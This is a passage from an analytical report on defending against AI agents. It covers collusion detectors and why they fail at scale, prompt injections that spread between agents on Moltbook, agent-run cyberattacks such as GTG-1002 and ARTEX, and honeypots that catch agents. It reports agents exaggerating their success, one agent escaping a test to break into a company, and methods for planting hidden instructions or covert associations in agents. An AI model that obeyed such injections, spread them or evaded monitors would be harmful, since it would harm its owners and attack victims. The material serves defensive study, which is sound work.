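- Different agents reuse the same file identifiers or fingerprints of evidence.

Qi and colleagues propose these four signals as directions for defence, not as tested detectors, so the signals have no established detection or false positive rates. All four also occur in ordinary teamwork. A company's agents may mention the same customer database because they all need it, and software tools routinely reuse file fingerprints. The last signal may be especially common in CAESAR because the system requires its agents to label evidence and record its source, which other attackers need not do.

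The signal about a shared target would be easiest to test. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of mentioning a given server on any day. If the agents acted independently, about 10 would mention it on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 25 mentions would be very unusual. An analyst would still have to rule out a shared cause, such as a fault that sent many agents to the same server.

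CAESAR's results suggest that a coordinated team can be easier to detect than a single agent. In ten rounds of a simulated attempt to extract secrets through conversation, the target detected the team six times and a single agent twice, although the team obtained more secrets. Ten rounds against a simulated person are too few to establish a general pattern.

### From small groups to populations of thousands

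Most of these studies used a few agents that all belonged to a known group and worked on one task. In an open population, agents use different models, come and go, and work for operators who may not know about one another. Makins and colleagues' result suggests that these differences matter a lot, because detection depended on knowing which agents belonged together.

A threshold that works for a small group can also fail in a large one. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when any agent's score is more than three standard deviations above normal. If scores follow a bell curve and agents are independent, an honest group of five would trigger it about 0.7% of the time, and an honest group of 1,000 about 74% of the time. The defender would need a much higher threshold for the large group, which would miss more attacks. Examining pairs of agents makes the problem worse, because five agents form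 20 ordered pairs and 1,000 agents form 999,000.

Continuous monitoring gives more chances for a false alarm, and Rose and colleagues describe a way to control this. After each new observation, the monitor calculates how many times more likely that observation is under collusion than under honest behaviour, and multiplies its running product by that ratio. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α, the chance that an honest group ever triggers it is at most α. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100. If every message were 1.5 times as likely under collusion, the alarm would come after 12 messages. At that threshold, a defender watching 1,000 honest groups could still expect up to 10 false alarms.

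This guarantee assumes that honest agents' behaviour is known. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set on one group of prompts no longer gave the guaranteed false positive rate when the wording changed. Setting the threshold on prompts whose wording was not in the probe's training data helped, but an open population will keep producing new tasks and models as well as new wording.

Of these detectors, Brown and colleagues' monitor comes closest to being usable at scale, because it searches all traffic with little compute and examines only a few clusters closely. A provider could use control runs or probes to examine those clusters. Kaur and colleagues' test and the committee studies started with groups that researchers had already assembled, so their accuracy on clusters drawn from real traffic is unknown.

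## Tracking hostile messages that spread between agents

Agents can spread an attack without coordinating. A prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the author's instructions. If an agent obeys the text and repeats it, other agents may read the copy and do the same. Defenders have to trace the text itself, because a detector that looks for collusion may miss these agents, which have no shared aim and may never have exchanged a message directly.

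Lee and Tiwari (2024) described an attack they called Prompt Infection, in which a malicious prompt copies itself from one connected agent to the next, and compared it to a computer virus. Researchers could look for such attacks in public from 28 January 2026, when Moltbook opened as a social network for agents. Agents posted, commented and voted there, and people were supposed only to watch.

### From a post to an action

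Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a model access to its owner's files, accounts and command line. An attack on them would go through four steps:

1. Somebody publishes a post that contains instructions for agents.
2. Agents fetch the post on a schedule. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the default setup had them check Moltbook every 30 minutes.
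3. Some of the agents that read the post act on it, for example by voting for it, opening a link or installing software.
4. Some agents publish the instructions again, often in their own words, and others read the new version at their next check.

An agent can also save hostile instructions in its own files. OpenClaw agents can edit the checklist they follow at every scheduled check. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* points out that an agent might copy a malicious post into this checklist and then treat it as its owner's wishes. Deleting the post would not remove the copy, so responders also have to inspect the files that agents write for themselves.

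### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R. For a hostile message, R is the average number of new agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. The message spreads further if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. A simple version is:

R = q × m × a

Here q is the probability that an affected agent reposts the message, m is the number of new agents that read each repost, and a is the probability that a reader obeys.

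Suppose 100 agents have obeyed a post. One in ten reposts it, each repost reaches 200 new agents, and 4% of those obey. Each obeying agent therefore leads to an average of 0.1 × 200 × 0.04 = 0.8 more (R = 0.8), so the first 100 agents lead to 80 more, then 64, then 51. The total approaches 500. If reposts stay visible for longer and each reaches 300 new agents, R rises to 1.2. The next two rounds add 120 and 144 agents, and the tenth adds about 620. If agents check for posts every 30 minutes, ten rounds could take as little as five hours.

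R is different from the number of agents affected. If an attacker sends a message directly to 1,000 agents and none of them repeats it, its R is zero, and blocking the attacker's accounts ends the campaign. A message that has affected only ten agents but has an R of 1.2 will keep spreading after the attacker has gone.

To estimate R, an analyst needs to know:

- which agents fetched each post, and when (from the platform)
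- what each agent did next (from its operator)
- what an agent had read before it published its own version (from its operator, or partly from the platform)
- which accounts belong to the same person (from the platform, if it knows)

The public collections of Moltbook data contain posts, comments and account names, but they don't show which posts each agent read or which commands it ran. Researchers could count hostile posts but could not calculate R. Similar posts are a poor substitute for the missing data. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found the same message about creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 account names. This was probably one operator with many accounts rather than an outbreak, but an analyst who counted each new name as a newly affected agent would mistake it for one.

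An operator can get better data from its own agents by sending each one a harmless test message with a unique link. If agent B opens the link the operator sent only to agent A, the message must have passed from A to B, directly or through others.

### Who was on Moltbook

Moltbook reported about 1.5 million agents. The cloud security company Wiz found a misconfigured database that held the registrations. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, it listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register accounts in bulk, and the platform did not check whether an AI was behind them. In *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, the identity security company Permiso put the realistic number of agents at 10,000 to 15,000.

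Wiz also found that anyone could edit existing posts, and confirmed this by changing one. Moltbook fixed the last of these vulnerabilities on 1 February. The three largest studies of the platform's content all use posts from January, so the accounts named on some of those posts may not have written the text, and votes from that period are no more reliable.

Permiso studied the platform by joining it with an agent called Rufio, which it assigned to hunt for threats. Rufio began posting warnings and almost immediately received replies containing prompt injections, including one that tried to make it delete its own account. Permiso linked two of the accounts running injections and financial scams because both used the same cryptocurrency wallet. A shared wallet is better evidence of a link than shared wording, since anyone can copy a sentence but the payments go to whoever controls the wallet.

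The rates below describe Moltbook's first weeks, because little of the published evidence covers its later history. In early February it added a test meant to confirm that the poster was an agent, and at the end of that month it still had more than 1.5 million registered agents. In August, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) described it in the past tense, as a network that had connected tens of thousands of agents at its peak.

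### What the studies counted

Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, of the Norwegian institute Simula, built an observatory that collected Moltbook's posts as they appeared. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), they searched the first three days of posts for embedded instructions to agents. Zhang and colleagues searched a longer run of the same archive for patterns associated with seven kinds of attack. Because the two studies share data, the second does not independently confirm the first.

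The security firm 10a Labs collected its own data for *When Agents Talk* (2026), which the essay *No Agent's Land* reprints with a commentary. A language model sorted the posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious, and a security expert reviewed those it marked as malicious. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a study by a master's student, used a classification scheme built to find prompt injections.

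| Study | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Posts with embedded instructions to agents | 506 (2.6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January–5 February | Items matching attack patterns | 15,915 (3.3%) |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | Malicious posts, including scams and credential theft | 3,378 (1.5%) |
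| Keane | 137,014 items | Prompt injections | 13,799 (10.1%) |

These rates differ partly because the studies define prompt injection differently. Zhang and colleagues classed only 3.7% of their attacks as "prompt injection", or about 0.1% of all the material. They counted commands to the platform's programming interface separately, and these made up 61.5% of the attacks. Riegler and Gautam's main example of a prompt injection is a post containing such commands. Together, Zhang and colleagues' two categories make up about 2.1% of all the material, close to Riegler and Gautam's 2.6%.

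Two larger figures include more than malicious posts. Zhang and colleagues report that 28.7% of posts touch on safety-related themes, but these include consciousness, ethics and advice on defence. 10a Labs classified 18.3% of posts as harmful, but about 70% of those were "manipulative", a category that covers fear appeals and excessive flattery. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this category. An agent reading Moltbook would have met about one malicious post in every 68.

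A few accounts can also greatly affect the measured rate of harmful posts. On 31 January, two accounts that one person probably controlled published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. If 10a Labs' model marked all of these as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts in the study, and leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 18.3% to 15.6%. Riegler and Gautam collected only 60 posts from one of these accounts, because they stopped collecting that day with less than half of the platform's posts.

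Keane blames a single busy account for a fall in the measured injection rate from 18.85% in a first sample to 10.07% in a larger one. But the first sample had 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, or 8.8%, so on those counts the rate rose slightly.

10a Labs grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes by similarity of meaning. The classes are topics more than techniques, and several are kinds of cryptocurrency scam. The number of accounts behind each class helps in deciding how to respond. Two accounts wrote all 207 posts in the largest class, a trading scam, so a moderator could have stopped it by blocking both. In another class, 112 different accounts each wrote one post with scam links. An analyst would first have to find out whether one person ran those accounts or separate agents were passing the links on.

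### Signals that mislead

#### Comment counts

Some Moltbook posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments, but a small number of agents could have written them. Zenity Labs found that the list of popular posts barely changed, so agents fetched the same posts at every check and often commented again. One post stayed near the top for more than 17 days. An agent that checks every 30 minutes would read it 816 times in 17 days, and 140 such agents could leave about 114,000 comments. An analyst should measure a post's audience by counting distinct accounts, and distinct owners where possible, rather than comments.

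Zhang and colleagues' average vote score for attack posts is also a poor guide to how a typical attack post did. They report an average of 309, against 51 for normal posts, and conclude that the platform rewarded attacks. Their four highest-scoring attack posts have about 2.8 million points between them, which would be more than half of the total even if the average included all 15,915 flagged items.

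#### One person with many accounts

Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 accounts, or 13.7% of the total. The signs were similar names, duplicate posts and activity at the same times. Duplicate posts are fairly strong evidence of a common owner. Shared timing is weaker evidence, because unrelated agents could be following the same default schedule. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides a dataset that tracks the connections among Moltbook's agents over time, which researchers can use to develop better methods.

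#### People posing as agents

A researcher at the security company Tenable wrote a small program for posting on Moltbook, registered several accounts and pretended to be a bot. Tenable (2026) reports that nobody seemed to notice at first. An owner could also tell an agent exactly what to post. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler believes that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators on the platform to act that way.

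A hostile post poses the same risk to the agents that read it whether a person or an agent wrote it, so authorship matters little to a defender who wants to block it but a great deal to anyone using it as evidence of emergent behaviour. Activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European working hours, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. Many agents may instead have run on personal computers that their owners switched off at night.

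#### Posts about attacks

Keyword detectors often can't tell an attack from a discussion of one, because a warning that quotes a malicious instruction matches the same patterns as the original. Zhang and colleagues' examples of attacks include a report of a bug in the voting system, with working code, and a researcher's test of whether agents would obey a hidden request to reply with the word "pineapple". Neither is clearly misclassified, since the bug report could be misused and the test was an injection, though a harmless one.

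Agents often warned one another about hostile messages. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts that tried to get agents to transfer cryptocurrency, and other agents that explained the trick in the comments. A detector that counted those comments as attacks would report more attacks when agents posted more warnings. An analyst can check a sample of flagged items by hand to see whether each one tells the reader to do something or reports that someone else gave such an instruction.

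Replies are also an unreliable measure of whether an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, but an agent may agree to an instruction without acting on it, or follow it without replying. Zenity Labs had not verified whether any of the theft attempts it saw had succeeded.

### What Zenity Labs' campaign showed

Zenity Labs tested obedience more directly by publishing posts that invited agents to open a link to a website it controlled, and recording the visits. In under a week, the site received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 "agent endpoints" in more than 70 countries, 468 of them in the United States. Another Zenity page gives lower figures, over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests, perhaps from an earlier count.

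The researchers first tested their posts on agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models. These agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and posts that looked like spam. Posts that read like ordinary discussion of agent technology were much more effective, so a filter for crude commands would have missed them. The researchers also used several accounts to publish more often and vote for their own posts. One post had 35 votes, 14 of them from those accounts.

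An endpoint in this campaign is a unique network address that requested the page. Agents can share an address or use more than one. The posts were public, so a person or an automated crawler might have followed a link, although Zenity Labs treats every visitor as an agent. The researchers also did not know how many agents had read the posts, which leaves the share that obeyed uncertain. It would be about half if 2,000 agents had read them and about 2% if 50,000 had.

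The campaign is good evidence that a stranger could get many agents to contact an outside website. Even that could help an attacker, because a visit reveals an address and the page can contain further instructions. But opening links is normal for agents, and the owners of these agents might not have objected. Zenity Labs calls its map a botnet map, and a botnet's operator can send the same machines repeated orders and expect them to obey. To show that kind of control, the researchers would have needed the same agents to follow several different instructions, including some their owners would have refused, but they deliberately stopped at a harmless request.

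Zenity Labs also noticed other agents publishing variations of its posts, and gives three examples. This copying is the fourth step of the chain, so R was probably above zero. We can't tell whether it was close to 1 without knowing how many visits came from the copies. Zenity Labs found no sign of large-scale collaboration among the agents.

### Experiments on spread

Laboratory experiments can record every step that was missing from the Moltbook data. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied what they call mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on. They used a language model to rewrite candidate messages over many rounds and kept those that spread best, so their results describe messages selected for their ability to spread.

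In one setting, six agents shared a programming project and one of them tried to convert the others to a new idea. An agent counted as infected only if its notes at the end clearly argued for that idea. A fondness for whales spread more easily than harmful ideas. A message calling for AI to dominate people spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest.

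In the other setting, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept no memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. This setup gives a direct estimate of p, the probability that an infected agent infects another when they meet. A message spreads if each infected agent meets more than 1/p new agents. The messages here were requests for actions ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files.

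| Where the infected agent had saved the message | Share of meetings | Infections per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| In the file of standing instructions it reads at every start | 88% | 55% |
| In another file | 12% | 17% |

Together these give a p of about 50%, so the message would spread if each infected agent met more than two new agents. The difference between the rows also suggests that an unexpected change to an agent's standing instructions should trigger an alert, even if nobody has recognised the text as hostile.

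Messages about ideas often changed as agents passed them along. In one chain, a message promoting American dominance became a note about agents' dependence on Linux computers. It was still spreading, but a defender searching for the original wording or theme would have lost track of it.

#### How easily the spread stopped

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an agent became almost completely immune when they added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to its standing instructions. The protection held when they tried to develop messages to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its own files.

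An operator may not need to warn every agent to contain a message. If agents meet at random and a share v of them is immune, R falls to (1 − v) times its earlier value. The spread of a message with an R of 3 would stop growing once two thirds of the agents had the warning. Real agents do not meet at random, so an operator should start with those that read public content and those that many others read.

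The message also spread less among agents with work to do, which often forgot to pass it on, and among agents that knew they were on a social network, which trusted it less. In a replica of Moltbook, the researchers' method failed to produce a message that kept spreading. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and infected agents published copies that were too weak to infect others. The researchers achieved moderate spread, on Gemini 3 Flash, only by combining the message with conventional malware. They also searched real Moltbook posts and found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. Moltbook agents therefore encountered plenty of hostile text, but probably little of it spread far from agent to agent.

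#### Influence without a visible instruction

A warning may be less useful when the message contains nothing suspicious. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, used the fact that a model can associate a number with an unrelated idea. In one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for the number 613 made the model more likely to answer "lion" when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and spread its preference. The later agents then named the linked animal more often, although the animal did not appear in any message kept for analysis. In a related test, the method made other agents less truthful.

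A filter that searches messages for the target idea would miss this. However, the effect weakened at every step towards the normal rate. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also changed the agents' answers, so only part of the change came from the hidden association. The associations also differ between models, so a chain of agents using different models should be harder to influence this way than six copies of one model.

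#### Repeated exposure

The formula for R treats each reading as a separate chance to affect an agent. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found instead that the probability of adopting a belief rises along an S-shaped curve as exposure increases, so the first few exposures have little effect and the next few have a large one. Someone with many accounts could exploit this by making one claim appear to come from several independent agents. An estimate of R from the first days of a campaign could be too low, because agents had not yet seen the message often enough to be affected by it.

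The same study found that a belief was harder to remove from a population than to prevent. Giving agents an opposing belief beforehand could stop them from adopting the new one at all. A warning added after a message has become common will therefore probably work less well than in experiments where most agents started out uninfected, and the operator may have to restore the agents' files to how they were before the first exposure.

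## Recognising attacks that people run with agents

Analysts try to work out who is directing agents against a target, and how those people operate, by profiling the campaign's infrastructure, pace, tools, choice of targets and division of work between people and agents. Some of these clues are less informative than they used to be. A very fast pace once suggested a simple script, for example, but an agent can work almost as fast and still respond to what it finds.

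### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It named the responsible group GTG-1002 and judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

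The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the operators' software then had Claude split the attack into small technical jobs for other copies of Claude. These agents scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. People decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials on other machines, and what data to take. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the break-in.

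Anthropic estimates that agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity but does not define a unit of work. Measured by time, the person's share in the example would be about 1% to 14%. The estimate supports the claim that agents did most of the hands-on work, but it isn't precise enough to compare with figures for other campaigns.

The pace is better evidence that agents were involved. At its peak, the campaign sustained several operations per second, which a person typing instructions could not do. Anthropic also points to the large difference between how much data went into the model and how much text came out, a sign that the agents were analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

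The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each small job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say which signal it noticed first. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Its report describes a well-resourced, professional group with targets that would interest an intelligence service. The operators seem to have passed their access to other teams once they had what they wanted. These details are consistent with a state campaign, but criminals sell access too, and none of the details point to China in particular.

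The report contains no network addresses, file hashes or account names, and does not explain how Anthropic decided who was responsible. Security researchers criticised these omissions because other companies could not search their own logs for the group or check Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic may have had strong evidence in its account records that it did not want to reveal.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

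GTG-1002's operators had to build their own software to coordinate the agents, but within a year attackers could download something similar. ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code after attacks on South Korean finance companies. By then, other users had made more than 12,000 copies of the project.

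An ARTEX operator sets a goal, and a model breaks it down into checkable objectives. "Planner" and "worker" agents then plan and carry out the attack, and a "reporter" agent writes up the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. ARTEX relies on outside models rather than its own, so an operator can change the model and keep the rest of the system.

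People direct some campaigns more closely than others. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations with accidentally exposed databases. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set the goals and gave no further instructions, while agents produced 400,791 messages working on 292 objectives, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China, kept a person involved in key decisions when it used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

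Other groups use AI only for preparation. Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) describes three sets of servers, examined by the security company TrendAI, that were used in attacks mainly on Japan. On the first, 44 agents running on the CyberStrikeAI framework did everything from scanning to writing reports, and tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses. On the second, a human attacker used models to plan attacks and develop tools. On the third, AI had apparently helped only to write the tools and scripts. TrendAI inferred this with high confidence from the style of the scripts, but had no direct evidence.

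As of September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. But in November it described a framework called exploit_agent, which looked for flaws that newly released patches had fixed, then wrote and launched attacks on them with no person involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the evidence came from a server the operator had left exposed. The server held comments in Russian, and data from victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

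Such servers show analysts the operator's side of an attack, which a victim's logs can't, but agents' own records can exaggerate what they achieved. GTG-1002's agents sometimes claimed that credentials worked when they didn't, or presented public information as a discovery. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents sometimes took a successful response from a server as proof that they had stolen money, though the attacker earned nothing. An analyst who counted victims from the agents' reports would have counted too many.

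### From a shared tool to a named actor

Traces of ARTEX are weak evidence of who used it. Microsoft has seen at least six groups linked to China or North Korea use the framework, along with financially motivated criminals. The user may not be an attacker. In November, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a security researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped from a test and broken into one of the company's internal applications.

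An operator's server setup can be more distinctive. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so one operator or hosting company may have set up each block. Counting every console as a separate attacker could therefore greatly overstate the number of attackers. On 155 of the machines, Censys also found other tools that it classes as threats. If two servers share an unusual combination of tools, that may help link them.

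Network addresses are a less reliable way to recognise these attacks. In a campaign that Google's incident responders investigated, agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours while running from a victim's cloud account, so other targets would have seen traffic from a legitimate company. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the agents also changed addresses without human help.

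Comparing targets can reveal links between attacks that look unrelated to each victim. A security subsidiary of the Japanese company GMO found six servers launching AI-powered attacks, each roughly associated with industries such as finance, e-commerce or logistics. Almost all the targets were Japanese, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026). The targets seem to have been divided among the servers deliberately, though GMO did not say who operated them.

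Amazon obtained unusually direct evidence of operators' plans from its decoys, which imitated services for accessing AI models. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests that contained the agents' working memory, including records of their campaigns. In one campaign, operators had told agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Some instructions excluded targets in mainland China.

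Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* lists four reasons for this conclusion, but each has another possible explanation.

| Amazon's evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Prompts in simplified Chinese | The operators are Chinese speakers who live elsewhere or have no link to the state |
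| Settings for China's time zone | Someone copied a configuration file from another user |
| Targets consistent with Chinese interests | Criminals anywhere can sell or use stolen access to AI models |
| Tools used mostly by groups linked to China | Anyone can download a copy of ARTEX |

These four pieces of evidence are stronger together than any one alone, but they are not independent, because a Chinese-speaking criminal with no government connection could account for all of them. Moderate confidence in a link to China therefore seems about right. The evidence for state direction is weaker.

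Language is more useful for separating groups than for locating them. Trend Micro, TrendAI's parent company, describes two groups whose agents used very similar tactics and several of the same tools. It distinguishes them mainly because one works in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. The working language on all three sets of servers aimed at Japan was simplified Chinese, but TrendAI did not conclude that one group ran them all. An operator's own instructions are probably the best sample, because a model can write in almost any language.

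Analysts had similar problems before attackers used agents. "Lazarus" began as a name for one North Korean group and now covers many subgroups, which share infrastructure, malware and ways of approaching victims. *Tempted to Classifying APT Actors* (2025), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, argues that defenders still need to tell the subgroups apart. Trend Micro's *スレットアトリビューション・フレームワーク* describes an attribution method that scores each piece of evidence, maps the relationships between incidents and checks for bias. The method also keeps related incidents in a provisional cluster before naming the actor. For agent campaigns, that stage gives analysts time to find out whether incidents share an operator or only a popular agent framework.

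### Traces that carry over from the accidental swarm

Three of the habits that Fetterman catalogued in the OpenAI agents may carry over to frameworks such as ARTEX: stored results, bursts and pauses, and self-applied labels.

Attacking agents store results. GTG-1002's agents kept running notes on services, credentials and progress so that operators could resume a campaign or hand it to someone else. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) describes another case, in which about a dozen agents developed malware for a ransomware attacker and committed every version to version control. Anyone could read the results stored on DseWiki, but an attacker's notes are normally on a private server. Defenders see them only if the operator makes a mistake, a provider holds a copy or the agents send them to a decoy.

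Bursts are easier to observe because they show up in the victim's logs. Google recorded ARTEX producing 27 events in 23 seconds while it checked an account's permissions on Amazon's cloud. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* also describes an intrusion in which errors suggested that several sub-agents had overwritten one another's work. Such collisions are evidence that more than one agent was active, even when nobody can read the agents' messages.

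An agent leaves labels behind when it has to name something on the victim's system. In November 2025 an attacker gained administrator rights in an Amazon cloud environment in about eight minutes. The security company Sysdig found sessions with names such as "explore", "escalation" and "claude-session", according to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026). The attacker's code also referred to accounts and a GitHub repository that did not exist, probably because a model had invented them. Like the agents' names on DseWiki, a label such as "claude-session" is only weak evidence of which model was involved.

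When attackers own their infrastructure, defenders don't have the public messages, edit histories and visitor logs that investigators had on DseWiki. A victim of ARTEX sees only the effects on its own machines, and often has to infer how the work was divided from timing and errors.

### Agent honeypots

A honeypot for agents is often a fake server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its tool descriptions are written to tempt visitors, for example by offering cloud credentials. The credentials are fake or closely monitored, so the defender can see what a visitor tries to do with them.

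A defender can also place a decoy inside an organisation. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes adding a fake server to the settings of a developer's AI agent. An intruder who reads the settings while looking for further targets may contact the server and reveal the break-in. Legitimate users have no reason to contact it, so false alarms are rare as long as the developer's own agent does not connect to it automatically.

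#### Separating agents from people and scripts

Contact with a decoy suggests hostile intent but does not show whether the visitor is an agent. *Hunting for AI hackers* describes how Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, modified existing honeypots to look for agents. Its decoy was a server that accepted remote logins and contained text written to influence a language model. The researchers checked whether visitors reacted to the text, and how quickly.

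An ordinary script ignores planted text because nobody programmed it to respond. A person can understand the text but needs time to read it and reply. A visitor that reacts sensibly within a few seconds is therefore likely to be an agent. The test misses agents that ignore the text, and it can't easily distinguish an independent agent from a person pasting output into a chatbot.

Amazon used timing differently after a visitor found one of its fake MCP servers. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the visitor correctly used the tool that supplied decoy credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy.

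Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) explains why Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have matched the visitor's pace but could not have used tools it was not written for. The evidence that the visitor was an agent is good, but the evidence that it was autonomous is weaker, because a person could have stepped in during the longer pauses.

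#### Counts and false alarms

Three deployments give an idea of how often agents turn up, though they count different things.

| Decoy | What reached it | What the operators found |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research's login server, about three months | 8,130,731 interaction attempts | 8 possible AI-driven attacks |
| Fake MCP server, May–July 2026 | About 1,000 sources, 596 of which used the protocol | 24 sources that exploited the server |
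| Amazon's MadPot network, 2026 | Nearly 2 billion hostile interactions a day | Several agent cases, including the visitor with 94 actions |

None of these deployments has a published false positive rate. Palisade's eight cases amount to about one in a million attempts, so a test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million would have produced about the same number with no agents present. The researchers were right to call them possible attacks. The result still suggests that detectable agents were very rare among attackers at the time of the study, before ARTEX and similar frameworks had spread.

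The fake MCP server gives better evidence of hostility. OffSeq reports that attackers later used three of the stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account. Tool calls also rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. But scripts can use MCP too, so the 24 sources were not necessarily agents. The 572 that used the protocol without exploiting the server may have included researchers and commercial scanners, so treating them all as attackers would have produced many false alarms.

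The median time before an attack on a new AI honeypot in Amazon's network fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Honeypots can therefore quickly collect attackers' new tools and techniques. However, they mostly attract attackers who scan widely, and could easily miss a group like GTG-1002, whose operators chose their targets by hand.

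Decoys can also slow agents down. Tracebit (2026), a security company, tested an agent using OpenAI's Astra model and found that it spent 81 minutes on an attack when the network contained several kinds of deception, compared with 9 minutes without them. It completed an average of 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4, and the cost of running the model rose from $5.55 to $21.77. Some agents abandoned real targets after reading a fake report that described those targets as decoys. These were controlled tests, and attackers may adapt once they expect such tricks.

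### How long signatures last

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argued in May 2026 that attacking agents would vary their behaviour so much that signatures would be harder to establish and would expire sooner. Some later evidence supports this. Google found that the new frameworks generate attack code for a single use, and the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX by late November.

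Attackers who use agents can also replace their infrastructure quickly. TrendAI obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used an AI agent to run a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* reports that the agent moved the botnet to a new control server in six minutes. Everything needed to run the server fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes. Taking down a server still interrupts the operation, but the operator could replace it before most defenders had shared the old address.

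Behaviour has stayed useful for recognising these attacks longer than identifying details have. Microsoft found that attackers vary the network addresses and other identifying details of the ARTEX AI framework, but that the framework relies on existing penetration-testing tools and techniques. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) adds that its varied requests, rapid retries and quick moves between stages of an attack stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly describes agent frameworks in general as tools that "trade stealth for speed".

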